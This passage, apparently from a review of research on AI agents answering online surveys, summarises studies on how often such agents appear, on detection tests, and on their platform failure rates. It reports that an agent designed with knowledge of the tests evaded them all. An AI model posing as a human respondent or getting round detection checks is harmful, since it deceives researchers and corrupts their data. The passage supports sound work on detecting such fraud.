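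Westwood showed what such a program can do but did not measure how many are in use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think he overstates the danger and confuses separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study whose answer is "not yet". Some of the critics have a stake in the matter, since both author lists include employees of Prolific and a former adviser to it. But they are right that much bad data comes from people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, one researcher found that respondents who looked like bots were people abroad filling in surveys for money. Real participants may also get help from a chatbot. In a pilot on Prolific described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants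 copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of how common AI programs are among online survey respondents, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents but hardly any people. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6% (Prolific) to 41% (MTurk). If the tests catch every AI program, the correction for false alarms used above for coding lowers these figures to about 4% and 40%. Some of those who failed may be people who pasted in their answers, and the estimates are rough because each platform had only 76 to 205 respondents.

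The tests caught every agent designed by outside experts who had not seen the tests. An agent whose designer knew the tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents can't make money. This is reassuring about ordinary fraud, but not about someone willing to pay to influence a poll. Researchers should therefore keep their tests secret and change them often.

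Researchers should also report their results with and without the suspect responses. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. Excluding the responses that failed a test lowered the MTurk average to 1.22 and removed three-quarters of the apparent difference in moral views.
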